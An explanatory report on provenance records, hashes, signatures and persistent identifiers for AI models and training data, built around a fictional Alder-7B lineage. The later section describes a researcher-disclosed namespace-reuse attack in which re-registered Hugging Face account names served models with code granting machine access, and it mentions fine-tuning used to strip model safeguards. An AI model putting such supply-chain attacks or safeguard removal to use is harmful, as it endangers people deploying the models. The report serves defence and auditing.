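# Persistent identifiers and provenance records for AI models and training data

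## What an auditor needs to know about a model's origin

A provenance record for an AI model lists who released it, what data and earlier models went into it, and what anyone has changed since. A persistent identifier is a name that an organisation commits to keep pointing at the same object, even if the object moves. A DOI, for example, still leads to a journal article after the publisher rebuilds its website. Librarians and software engineers developed both tools for papers, datasets and programs. Auditors, regulators and users now need them for models too, because people copy models, alter them and pass them on.

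Developers build most open language models out of other language models, as Ritch (2026) notes in *Spanner*, and often document the result incompletely. Hugging Face, the main site for publishing downloadable models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on verifying model parentage. An uploader can declare a model's parent, meaning the model it was built from, but the field is optional and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* cites a count by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of the models had no documented parent. Some of those presumably have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, so the true gap is smaller than the figure suggests, though by an unknown amount.

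### How one model comes from another

The example throughout is a fictional model, Alder-7B. Like any language model, it consists of an architecture (the plan of the calculation) and weights (the numbers that training produces and the calculation uses). Its 7 billion weights take up 14 GB at 2 bytes each.

The model's developer trained it on version 2 of a text collection named Grove. Training begins with more or less random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of steps, and the developer occasionally saves a copy, called a checkpoint. The released model is usually one checkpoint among many, so a model's name is less exact than it looks. For example, Pythia-410M, a small model that researchers use to study training, exists in two versions from separate training runs, each with public checkpoints, so the name fits many different sets of weights.

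Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most start from someone else's checkpoint. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the usual ways to do this. The most common is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In the example, a clinic fine-tunes Alder-7B on 20,000 of its own questions and answers and publishes the result as Alder-Clinic. The new model has the same architecture and size (14 GB), but any of its 7 billion parameters may have changed slightly.

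The clinic could also have trained an adapter, a small set of additional numbers, while keeping the original weights frozen. For each weight matrix it changes, the adapter holds two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. One of the two starts at zero, as *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes for its own adapters, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 32 have 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 in total, or 1.6% as many. However, an adapter works properly only with the exact checkpoint its maker trained it on, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no dependency file records this coupling and no software enforces it.

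Anyone can fold an adapter into its base model by adding the change to the weights, which leaves no separate adapter file as evidence. Folding is not always exact. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) expanded a compressed model, added the adapter and compressed the result again, which introduced roughly 0.1 to 0.3% relative error each time. Two people who fold the same adapter into the same model by different methods can therefore end up with different files.

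Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest one. If the permitted values lie 0.05 apart, weights of 0.1337 and 0.1402 both become 0.15, and nobody can recover the originals from the rounded copy. In the example, a stranger downloads Alder-Clinic, quantises it to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to about 3.5 GB, and uploads it as WillowMed without mentioning the clinic or Alder-7B. Quantising a model is not improper in itself. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site's guide to the description page of a model, describes a `base_model` field for naming the parent and four labels for the relationship (finetune, adapter, quantized, merge). Hugging Face advises people who publish quantised copies to put them in a separate repository and fill in that field, but the stranger leaves it blank.

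A merge combines the weights of two or more models without any training, in the simplest case by averaging them. If a weight is 0.12 in one parent and 0.18 in the other, it is 0.15 in an equal merge. Fine-tunes, quantised copies and merges are all derivatives, meaning models whose weights came from changing another model's weights.

In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The student may come to behave much like the teacher, even though it inherits none of the teacher's weights. This matters to anyone investigating a model's parentage from the outside because, as Ritch observes, tests on outputs alone cannot distinguish a student from a model derived from the teacher's weights.

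### Four questions

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put the auditor's problem as "What model is this?" and what has happened to it since its release. For practical work it helps to split this further:

- Are these the same files?
- Who released them?
- What data, training and earlier models were they made from?
- Is this the model in use?

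Regulators have arrived at a similar list. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in final form on 10 July 2025 according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), includes a documentation form. The copy in IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the model's name and public versions, for any earlier models that the provider modified, and for evidence of authenticity, such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed, or the URL endpoint" for a service. The endpoint is the weaker evidence because a web address shows where a service can be reached but not which weights produce its answers.

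The four questions call for different kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from using one kind for a question it cannot settle. An assigned name is a label that somebody has chosen for something, such as "Alder-7B", a repository address or a DOI. People need names to refer to a project or a release as a whole, but the link between a name and its object depends on the care of whoever maintains it. *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (Di Cosmo, Gruenpeter and Zacchiroli, 2020) compared four common systems (Handle, DOI, ARK and PURL) and found that none of them provides a way to verify that a retrieved object is the one the name originally referred to.

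Their remedy for source code is to compute the identifier from the object itself with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The glossary entry *hash function*, from the US standards institute NIST, compares this value to a fingerprint of the file. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the value is 64 characters long whether the file holds one sentence or the 14 GB of Alder-7B. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same value, or to construct a file that matches a given value. Anyone who has the developer's published hash can therefore compute the hash of a downloaded copy and compare the two, without having to trust the site that supplied the copy.

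A hash identifies exact bytes, whereas names, as *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) notes, attach at coarser levels that mean something to people, such as a project or a release. The hashes of WillowMed and Alder-Clinic are completely different, even though one model is a rounded copy of the other. A mismatch proves that two files differ, but it doesn't show whether they differ by one corrupted byte or by a whole training run.

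An auditor needs a digital signature to establish who released a file. The signer computes it from the file, or from its hash, with a private key that only the signer holds, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *digital signature*, a properly implemented signature proves where the data came from and that they have not changed, and it prevents the signer from later denying having signed. All of this depends on knowing whose key it is, because WillowMed could have a valid signature from the stranger.

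A signature on its own also doesn't show what the signer is claiming. It might mean "I made this", "I tested this" or "I approve this for release", and signer and verifier have to agree beforehand which. An attestation states the claim explicitly. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a set of specifications for securing software builds, defines an attestation as an authenticated statement about an artifact, which the statement usually identifies by its hash. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype platform that trains models and documents the training automatically, the attestations contain SHA-256 hashes of the datasets, the models and the measured results. An attestation is therefore the natural form for a record of derivation, such as "the model with this hash came from the dataset with that hash, by this procedure". The signature still authenticates only the person or system making the statement.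 If the clinic attests that it used only de-identified records, a valid signature proves that the clinic made the claim, but not that the claim is true.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned name, such as "Alder-7B" | None of the four alone; it fixes which release people are talking about | Whether the files at hand belong to that release |
| Identifier computed from content | Are these the same files? | Who made them, and how |
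| Signature | Who released them? | What they contain and what they came from |
| Record of derivation | What data, training and earlier models were they made from? | Whether the statement is true |

No row of the table covers the model in use. Covering it would require someone to connect a record about files to a running system, which users often see only through a web interface. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the responses of such systems, cites audits in which many endpoints deviated from the reference model and some served a different model from the one they advertised.

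### Lineage as a graph

Individual records of derivation become much more useful once somebody joins them up. The result is a directed graph. Its nodes are datasets, runs and models, and each arrow points from an input to the run that used it, or from a run to what it produced. For the example it looks like this:

```
Grove, version 2
      |
      v
pretraining run
      |
      v
Alder-7B (14 GB)        clinic's questions and answers
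      |                              |
      +--------------+---------------+
                     v
              fine-tuning run
                     |
                     v
           Alder-Clinic (14 GB)
                     |
                     v
          quantisation run (4 bits)
                     |
                     v
            WillowMed (3.5 GB)
```

Cesarano and Monperrus draw the runs as arrows rather than nodes. Giving each run its own node makes it easier to record multiple inputs, which runs often have, and provides a place for facts such as the date, settings and hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus would also add policy decisions to the graph, such as the benchmark threshold that determined which checkpoint shipped. An auditor needs these decisions to learn why one checkpoint shipped rather than another, but not to trace the model's descent.

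The equivalent graph for ordinary software is easier to handle. A program built twice from the same source in the same environment should be identical, so an outsider can rebuild it to check the record. But two training runs with the same data and settings produce different weights, because small variations in the order of calculations accumulate over millions of steps. An auditor therefore has only the record to show how the model was made, and cannot confirm it with a hash. Models also tend to have several parents. A merged model has an arrow from each source model, and a distilled student is connected to its teacher through the dataset of the teacher's outputs. The graph should show where a model inherited weights and where it only learned from outputs.

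An auditor can search the graph in both directions. A backward search from WillowMed reaches both datasets and both earlier models. A forward search from the clinic's questions and answers reaches Alder-Clinic and WillowMed, but not Alder-7B. These searches work only if the arrows are recorded. Because the stranger declared no parent, no public record contains the last two arrows, and a forward search from Grove finds two affected models instead of three.

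### What the records are for

When a dataset turns out to be bad, an investigator has to search forward for the models built from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could automate the withdrawals, because no software connected the dataset to its downstream models and nobody could list them all.

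Licences raise a similar problem. Suppose that Alder-7B's licence requires every derivative to name its parent. The stranger is in breach, but to enforce the licence, the developer has to find WillowMed among millions of repositories and then show that it descends from Alder-7B. Casper and colleagues suggest that statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently could help. A model's stated parentage can also be wrong. In September 2024, Reflection-70B was marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, but volunteers compared weights and found that the claims did not hold up.

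Researchers also need provenance to interpret repeated evaluations. If someone repeats an evaluation of Alder-7B and gets a lower score, they need to know whether the original result was wrong or the two teams tested different files. Di Cosmo and colleagues note that checking that a copy of source code is byte-identical lets researchers rule out corruption and tampering before they investigate further. This check is usually impossible for a model behind a web service. Cesarano and Monperrus recall an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. Users had no public changelog and could not return to the earlier version.

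Origin records matter most for interpreting safety tests, because a test result covers only the weights tested. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, even unintentionally, and Casper and colleagues list merging and quantisation among the other changes known to impair safety. They add that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. A favourable report on Alder-7B is therefore weak evidence about Alder-Clinic and weaker still about WillowMed. Casper and colleagues also checked the technical documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of provenance techniques, though some developers may use them without reporting it.

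The same problem arises inside a single organisation between approval and deployment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature on running machine learning systems, states that reliable lineage requires showing that the datasets, code, settings and model approved in validation correspond to those in production. If the clinic's safety team approves the 14 GB Alder-Clinic but its engineers save memory by installing a 4-bit copy under the same name, the team has not approved the file that patients will use.

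## Choosing an identifier for a model or dataset

If the developer of Alder-7B renames the repository or moves it to another host, links to the old address in papers and audit reports may stop working. A persistent identifier avoids this by putting a lookup table between the link and the object. The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers, describes how this works for DOIs. For Alder-7B the steps would be:

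1. The developer uploads the model to a repository and fills in a description, with at least a creator, title, publisher, year and type of object.
2. The repository registers a DOI, say 10.99999/k7q2, with a registration agency. The record holds the description (the metadata) and the model's current address.
3. A reader clicks on the DOI. The resolver looks up the address and redirects the reader's browser there.
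4. The reader arrives at a landing page, which describes the model and explains how to get it.
5. If the model moves, the repository changes the address in the record and the DOI stays the same.

*Best Practices for DOI Registration*, from DataCite, the agency that registers DOIs for most datasets and software, allows an organisation to assign DOIs only to content it is responsible for and can update. Some organisations check this before issuing a DOI. Queen Mary University of London's *digital object identifier doi requests at queen mary* describes a legal responsibility to keep its DOIs working, so the university first asks for confirmation that the hosting site will last.

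DataCite requires the landing page and the metadata to be public, but not the object itself. A company that keeps a model's weights secret could still register a DOI for the model, which would give regulators and auditors a stable way to refer to it.

### DOI, Handle, ARK and PURL

All four schemes map a fixed name to an address that can change. They differ mainly in who maintains the lookup table and who pays for it.

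| Scheme | Who runs it | Cost | What it promises | If the owner closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | The non-profit DOI Foundation, through twelve registration agencies | Organisations pay to assign DOIs; lookups are free | A name that nobody can delete, with public metadata | The DOI still redirects, but to a dead address until someone updates the record |
| Handle | The DONA Foundation oversees the global registry; prefix holders run local services | Registration and annual fees for a prefix | Lookup only | Lookups fail unless someone takes over the local service |
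| ARK | Each organisation arranges its own resolver | No charge per identifier | Whatever the owner commits to; metadata are optional | Links fail unless someone takes over the resolver |
| PURL | The Internet Archive runs the best-known server | Free | A redirect only | The redirect survives, but leads to a dead address until someone edits it |

The DOI system looks up identifiers through the Handle System, so its technology does not make DOIs more durable than other Handles. LYRASIS's *What are ARKs?* points out that no scheme prevents the main causes of broken links, such as lost funding, deliberate removal and neglect. Supporters of ARKs have an interest in playing down the advantages of DOIs, but the DOI Foundation's *The Foundation* also acknowledges that persistence "doesn't happen automatically".

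One advantage of a DOI is that institutions already know how to use it. *Best practices in software citation* (2026) recommends DOIs for software because journals can process them and agencies such as DataCite track citations to them. The same reasoning applies to a model that people will cite in papers and audits.

ARKs and PURLs are more attractive than DOIs for large numbers of small objects. The ARK Alliance counts 15.3 billion ARKs and 417 million DOIs. A dataset can also combine schemes. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) used a DOI for its whole dataset and PURLs for the individual scenarios, runs and results inside it.

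### One identifier or several

A version DOI identifies one release, while a concept DOI identifies the whole series and normally leads to the latest release. The data behind *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on auditing compressed models, have a concept DOI and separate DOIs for versions 1.0.0 and 1.2.0. The paper cites the DOI for 1.2.0 because it leads to "one frozen state". It also lists the superseded DOI so that anyone using it can tell which release they have.

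An auditor should also cite the DOI of the version tested. If a report on Alder-7B 1.0 gives only the concept DOI, readers who follow it after the next release will find version 1.1, which the auditor did not test.

It is less obvious how large a change needs a new version DOI. DataCite recommends one for each major version, but lets the owner keep the old DOI for minor versions and even add files under it. *Algorithmic Identity Based on Metaparameters* (Braga, Braga and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new DOI when a developer completely retrains a model, and only a new version number for small fixes.

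These rules are too loose for weights, since even a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards. A safer policy is to assign a new version DOI whenever the developer changes a file that affects the model's output. These files include the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. If only the description changes, the developer can update the metadata and keep the DOI.

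*Data and code from* (2024), a deposit of data and pretrained models for studying gut microbes, has one DOI but three dated versions. The model archive is 146.81 MB in all three, while the README file grew from 14 KB to 24 KB. Probably only the README changed, but neither the DOI nor the file sizes can confirm that.

Checkpoints raise the question of scale. Suppose that Alder-7B's developer has published two versions of Grove, two releases of Alder-7B, and 140 checkpoints from the training run. A sensible policy creates seven DOIs:

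| Object | Concept DOIs | Version DOIs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove, versions 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Alder-7B, releases 1.0 and 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 140 checkpoints, as one set | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All** | **2** | **5** | **7** |

A DOI for each checkpoint would bring the total to 146, and somebody would have to maintain all of them. Most of the checkpoints will never be cited. A researcher who needs one can cite the DOI of the set and add the exact revision, and the developer can still register a separate DOI for a checkpoint that becomes important.

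The count excludes Alder-Clinic and WillowMed because the developer isn't responsible for them. The clinic would register its own model and could link it to Alder-7B in the metadata using DataCite's `IsDerivedFrom` relation.

### Names and revisions on Hugging Face

Most people who download Alder-7B will use its Hugging Face name rather than a DOI. The name consists of the author and the model, as in `alder-lab/Alder-7B`. Only one repository can have a given name at a time, but owners can rename repositories, and someone else may later take the old name.

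Each repository uses Git, which tracks changes to files. Every saved set of changes is a commit, and Git gives it a 40-character ID computed from its content and history. A branch is a movable label that points to the latest commit in a series. The default branch is `main`, so software that requests `alder-lab/Alder-7B` without specifying a version gets whatever `main` contains at the time. If the developer replaces the weights, the clinic's engineers could install a different model without changing their own code. To prevent this, they should specify the full commit ID.

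Developers can also use branches for checkpoints. The Pythia models, for example, have a branch for each published training step, with names such as `step3000`. Branch names are easier to read than commit IDs, but an owner can move a branch to a different commit, so an audit report should still give the commit ID.

Commit IDs have two limitations. First, a commit covers the whole repository, so correcting a typo in the model card produces a new ID even though the weights are the same. Second, as Braga and colleagues note about Git in general, an owner can rewrite a repository's history. The ID in an old audit report would then still be correct, but the commit might no longer be available to download.

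### DOIs on Hugging Face

Hugging Face began issuing DOIs in 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, the owner of a model or dataset opens its settings, clicks "Generate DOI" and agrees to let the site pass their full name to DataCite. They can also edit the list of authors. The DOI is assigned to the revision that is current when it is generated.

Once a Hugging Face repository has a DOI, its owner can't delete it, rename it or change whether it is public without asking Hugging Face's staff. The owner can still change the files, but new weights don't have a DOI until the owner clicks "Generate new DOI", which also marks the previous DOI as outdated. The documentation doesn't mention concept DOIs. A developer who wants one can deposit the release on Zenodo, a repository that CERN supports, and use Hugging Face as a mirror. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*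 handles its data this way. The Hugging Face copy should not get its own DOI, because DataCite advises against a second DOI for identical content.

The lock that comes with a DOI keeps models available to readers, but it can cause problems for owners. In *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a dataset's publishers worried about legal trouble because it contained someone else's data. They could neither delete it nor make it private, and didn't know whom to contact. Checking the rights to a dataset before assigning a DOI can help avoid this problem.

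Few models on Hugging Face have DOIs. A list on the site contains 2,702 that do, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models from the site. The list appears to date from around the time the paper's data was collected. If so, about 0.15% of the models had a DOI.

Laufer and colleagues also found that models with DOIs were downloaded 29 times more than models without. They suggest that DOIs may make models more visible and trustworthy, or that people may register DOIs for models that are already popular and well documented. The second explanation clearly accounts for some of the difference, since the models with DOIs include GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, about three years before Hugging Face offered DOIs. Developers who register a DOI are also likely to write better documentation and promote their work in papers,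 both of which attract downloads.

A few very popular models can also raise an average sharply. If two models in a group of 100 have a million downloads each and the other 98 have 100 each, the mean is about 20,000, although a typical model has 100. To find out whether DOIs increase downloads, researchers would have to track each model's downloads before and after it gets a DOI and compare them with those of similar models that never got one.

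Nor is a DOI a sign of quality. The same list on Hugging Face includes models named "test", "testt" and "Testmodel".

### When the owner withdraws a model

Suppose the clinic discovers patients' names in its training data and withdraws both the dataset and Alder-Clinic. It can delete the files but not the DOIs, because a DOI can't be deleted once it is public. DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* recommends replacing the landing page with a tombstone, a page that describes the object and explains why it is no longer available. The repository creates the tombstone, points the DOI to it, and hides the DOI from DataCite's search, though the DOI still works. DataCite doesn't create tombstones automatically, but it offers a generic one for repositories that can't make their own.

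A good tombstone gives the full citation, the DOI and the reason for the removal. SND's *tombstone pages*, guidance from Sweden's national research data service, also recommends that software be able to read the notice and that the web server return the code 410 ("Gone"). For a model, it would also help to list the hashes of the withdrawn files and any known derivatives. A hospital with an old copy of Alder-Clinic could then confirm that it has the withdrawn model, but only if it looks up the DOI, since a tombstone does not notify anyone or disable copies. Users of WillowMed would have no reason to look, because the stranger never named the parent.

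### Identifiers designed for AI

*What is AIDOI?* presents an identifier scheme from Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Qatar specifically for AI models, datasets, workflows and outputs. An AIDOI record must state the sources of the data, the provenance of the model and the relative contributions of AI and humans. HBKU says a standard DOI, by contrast, identifies "a static document or dataset".

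That description understates what a DOI can do. A DOI can also identify software and models, and its owner can update its metadata and link it to other objects. AIDOI adds a requirement to fill in the provenance fields. This could be valuable because many uploaders leave optional fields blank, but only if somebody checks the answers. HBKU lists a validation step without explaining what it involves, and gives no figures on how many people use the scheme. It also doesn't say who would keep the resolver running if the university stopped.

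An AIDOI is not a DOI. The DOI Foundation's *Important Alerts* (2026) warns that only the foundation's registration agencies may issue DOIs, and lists several fake schemes, but not AIDOI. Crossref, the agency that handles most journal articles, says in *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) that other identifiers are legitimate as long as they don't pose as DOIs.

Braga and colleagues propose keeping the DOI and adding mandatory fields for models, including references to the training data, a link to the model card and a public key. A system presented as Alder-7B would receive a random number, sign it with the matching private key and return the signature for checking. This is a useful test of who operates the system, but it doesn't identify the weights, because the operator could use the same key with a different model.

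*AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that contribute to research. Each record lists the base model, its version and the human operator, so it describes a contributor rather than a set of files.

For most models and datasets, existing identifiers are enough if the owner picks the right one for each purpose:

| Purpose | Identifier to use | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss Alder-7B in general | Concept DOI | Which version anyone used |
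| Cite the release that an auditor tested | Version DOI, with the hashes of the files | That the release is what its description says |
| Install the same files every time | Hugging Face name and full commit ID | Who trained the model, and whether the commit will stay available |
| Refer to one of the 140 checkpoints | DOI of the set and full commit ID, or an ARK or PURL for each checkpoint | That the checkpoint comes from the stated training step |
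| Cite the clinic's private dataset | Version DOI with a public landing page | That the description matches the data |
| Refer to a withdrawn model | Its original DOI, leading to a tombstone | Whether anyone still uses a copy |

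## How identifiers fail, and how often

An auditor who opens an old report on Alder-7B will find links to the model, its training data and its documentation. Each link can fail in five ways, some of which produce no error message.

| Failure | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| The link is dead | An error, usually code 404 ("Not Found"), or no answer at all |
| The content has changed | A normal page or download, but not the one the report described |
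| The name now belongs to someone else | A normal page or download from a new owner, sometimes after a period of errors |
| The resolver or its records are neglected | A redirect to an old address, which may be dead |
| Nobody preserved the object | Nothing unusual until the host closes, then a dead link and no other copy |

Most of the evidence concerns research papers and datasets, whose links librarians have studied for more than twenty years. Model repositories are newer, and the evidence on them covers shorter periods.

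### Dead links

Ordinary web links provide a baseline for how often identifiers fail. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later. The Internet Archive estimates that its Wayback Machine, which saves copies of public web pages, has preserved about 15% of the pages that would otherwise be lost.

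DOIs fail much less often than ordinary URLs. Briney (2024), in *Measuring data rot*, tested 2,166 links to data that researchers at the California Institute of Technology had shared. She ran a script first, then tried the failed links by hand in a browser. After both checks, 13 of 744 DOIs had failed (1.7%), compared with 79 of 1,342 ordinary URLs (5.9%). Links that led straight to a file failed most often, with 7 of 16 ZIP files missing. That sample is small, but it suggests that an audit report should cite a model's landing page and not just the download address of its weights.

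Some of the gap between DOIs and URLs probably comes from the hosts. A repository that issues DOIs has usually promised to keep its content, while a laboratory running its own website has not. The 5.9% may be too low, since 13% of the URLs pointed only to a site's home page, which can keep working long after the data have gone.

These links were also recent. Briney tested them in May 2023, and about 80% came from papers published between 2020 and 2022. She estimates that availability falls by 2.6% for each year of a paper's age. She describes this as a fall in the odds that a link works, but her raw numbers fit a fall in the share of working links much better. If the share falls by 2.6% a year, about 15% of links are gone after six years (0.974⁶ ≈ 0.85). Among papers five to seven years old, she found between 9.8% and 20.8% of links missing, depending on the year. If the odds fell by 2.6%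 a year instead, a share that started at 98% would still be 97.7% after six years. Nearly all the missing links from those years were ordinary URLs and file addresses, so auditors shouldn't apply the 2.6% rate to DOIs.

Federer (2022), in *Long-term availability of data associated with articles in PLOS ONE*, tested links from papers that were all five to seven years old. Her script retrieved 75.1% of the URLs and 90.1% of the DOIs. DOIs did better than URLs, as in Briney's study, but the losses were larger, partly because the links were older and partly because scripts fail to retrieve links more often than people do.

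On Hugging Face, few models seem to vanish over short periods. Ajibode and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* and could not reach 95 of the repositories, or 0.18%. This figure covers losses during a single study, so it is not comparable with Pew's ten-year figure.

Hugging Face returns a 404 error for a deleted model, and according to its *Repository Settings*, outsiders get the same error when they visit a private repository. If the clinic makes Alder-Clinic private while it investigates a complaint, an auditor can't tell from the error whether the model was deleted. The audit report should therefore state that the model was unreachable on a given date, and leave the reason open until somebody has asked the clinic.

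### Why scripts find more dead DOIs than browsers do

Two studies of DOIs appear to contradict each other. *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web* (Klein and Balakireva, 2020) found that fewer than half of the DOIs tested worked consistently. Crossref's *What do we know about DOIs* reports that 97% work.

Klein and Balakireva drew 10,000 DOIs at random from a collection of more than 93 million and requested each one in four ways. One request was for only the headers, the technical information a server sends before a page. Another was for the page itself, and a third was the same but imitated some of a browser's settings. The fourth used software to operate a real browser, Chrome. They sent all the requests from a commercial cloud server and again from inside the network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which subscribes to many journals. A request succeeded if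 it ended at a page that loaded normally.

| Request | Succeeded from outside | Succeeded from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Headers only | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Simple page request | 53.1% | 76.1% |
| Page request with browser settings | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| Chrome | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| All four | 48.3% | 66.9% |

The last row shows how often all four methods succeeded. It doesn't show how many DOIs still lead somewhere, because a DOI that opens in Chrome but fails for a script counts as a failure. Klein and Balakireva argue that the inconsistency casts serious doubt on the persistence of DOIs. However, when they sent the same requests to 10,000 popular websites, only 53.6% succeeded all four times. Web servers in general treat scripts and browsers differently, and the DOI system can do little about it.

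In Crossref's test of 5,000 DOIs, a script loaded 66% of them and a normal, visible browser loaded 97%. Many publishers' sites also blocked browsers that ran invisibly on a server. Klein and Balakireva found a lower figure, 88%, for Chrome from outside, but they used a different sample, and some sites may have detected that software was operating the browser.

Both studies therefore show that most DOIs work for a person but many fail for a script. This matters to auditors, who normally use scripts because nobody can check thousands of links by hand. At Crossref's rates, a script that tests 1,000 DOIs reports about 340 failures. A visible browser would fail on only about 30, so at least 310 of the 340 (91%) are false alarms.

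Blocking is probably less of a problem on model hubs, which are designed for downloads by software, but hubs limit how many requests a user can send in a given time. In Federer's study, 183 links, all to GitHub or Zenodo, failed at first and worked a week later. The sites had refused the first requests because her script was sending too many. An auditor who gets the response code for this, 429, should slow the script down and try again.

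A sensible routine is to repeat a failed request on another day, then try a normal browser, before calling the link dead. The report should give the date, software, network and response code, so that someone who gets a different result can work out why.

### Changed content

A link can also work but lead to content that has changed since it was cited, a problem researchers call content drift. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2025) cites an earlier study in which more than 75% of the web pages cited in scholarly articles had since changed. Many of those changes may have been trivial, such as a new menu, but a link checker can't distinguish them from substantive ones, such as a new dataset.

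Federer checked whether working links led to the data, which is closer to what an auditor needs to know. She opened by hand 350 URLs and 350 DOIs that had passed the automatic test, and found the data for 98% of the DOIs but only 78% of the URLs. These losses come on top of the dead links, which the automatic test had already excluded. Some of the pages had presumably changed, while others may never have led directly to the data.

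Crossref tried to automate this check by searching each landing page for the work's title and DOI. Even in the visible browser, it found both for only 31% of the DOIs. The other 69% had not necessarily drifted, because over 40% of the DOIs led to PDF files, where a line break in a title is enough to make the search miss it. Briney didn't check for drift, so her 1.7% is a minimum.

Drift is a bigger risk for models than for papers because developers often replace the weights under an unchanged name on purpose. Version names are a poor guide to such changes. Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 ways of naming releases among the models they studied. About 41% of the changes to weight files appeared neither in the model's name nor in its documentation. They also found no significant difference between changes labelled major and those labelled minor. An auditor who sees Alder-7B go from 1.0 to 1.1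 therefore can't assume that little has changed. Even if the version number stays the same, the weights may differ, which the auditor can check by comparing hashes.

### Names that change hands

Hugging Face account names are unique but not permanent. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (September 2025) that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then publish a model under the old model's full name, and software that requested the model by name would download the replacement.

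Suppose the clinic publishes Alder-Clinic from an account named `elm-clinic`. The danger can then arise in two ways:

- **The clinic deletes its account.** Requests for the model return a 404. Software that depends on the model stops working, so users have a chance to notice. If a stranger then registers `elm-clinic` and uploads a model with the same name, the software starts working again, and the users may think that the clinic has fixed the problem.
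- **The clinic moves the model to another account and deletes the old one.** Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, with code 307. The software keeps working, so users have no reason to update the name. If a stranger registers `elm-clinic` and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect ends and the stranger's model takes over without any interruption.

Both codes are warning signs rather than proof, because a private repository also returns a 404 and a redirect can follow a harmless change of name. The auditor should check whether the redirect leads to a different account and whether the old account still exists. If the old account is gone, everyone who uses the model should switch to the new name. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend specifying an exact commit and keeping a verified copy of important models in storage the user controls.

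The researchers showed that the problem also affected services outside Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models, both offered models whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. Customers could choose these models from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue without ever visiting Hugging Face. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and used it to publish a model containing code that gave them access to the machine running the model. They removed the code after the demonstration.

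Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owner accounts no longer exist and blocks customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. This greatly reduces the risk on Vertex AI, although a daily scan could miss a name that somebody re-registers within hours of its deletion. The scan does not protect people who download models directly from Hugging Face.

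Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose account names were available, but they don't say how many projects they searched, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) measured a related problem in links to programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. Of 1,379 dead links, 212 (15%) led to GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register. The rate on Hugging Face may differ, and an available name only makes an attack possible. Still, the result suggests that auditors should treat a dead link to a model as a possible security problem.

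Names sometimes change owners for good reasons. In May 2025 the Debian project, which produces a widely used version of Linux, noticed that an organisation called "debian" already existed on Hugging Face. Hugging Face transferred the name to the project (Kastner, 2025, *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*). An auditor who relied on the name alone would not have known that its owner had changed.

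Web addresses can collide even when account names differ. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Space is My Zone* that apps belonging to two different Hugging Face users could share one address, because the site replaces the slash between the user name and app name with a hyphen.

DOIs offer some protection, since nobody can re-register an existing DOI. But a DOI only leads to a web address, and someone else can gain control of that address. Crossref describes cases where a publisher lets its domain name expire and a spam company buys it. The DOI still works, but it takes the reader to advertisements instead of an article.

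### Neglected resolvers and records

A resolver can run normally while its records go out of date because owners forget to update them. Klein and Balakireva point out that when a reader follows a DOI, only the first redirect comes from the DOI system. The publisher controls all the later ones.

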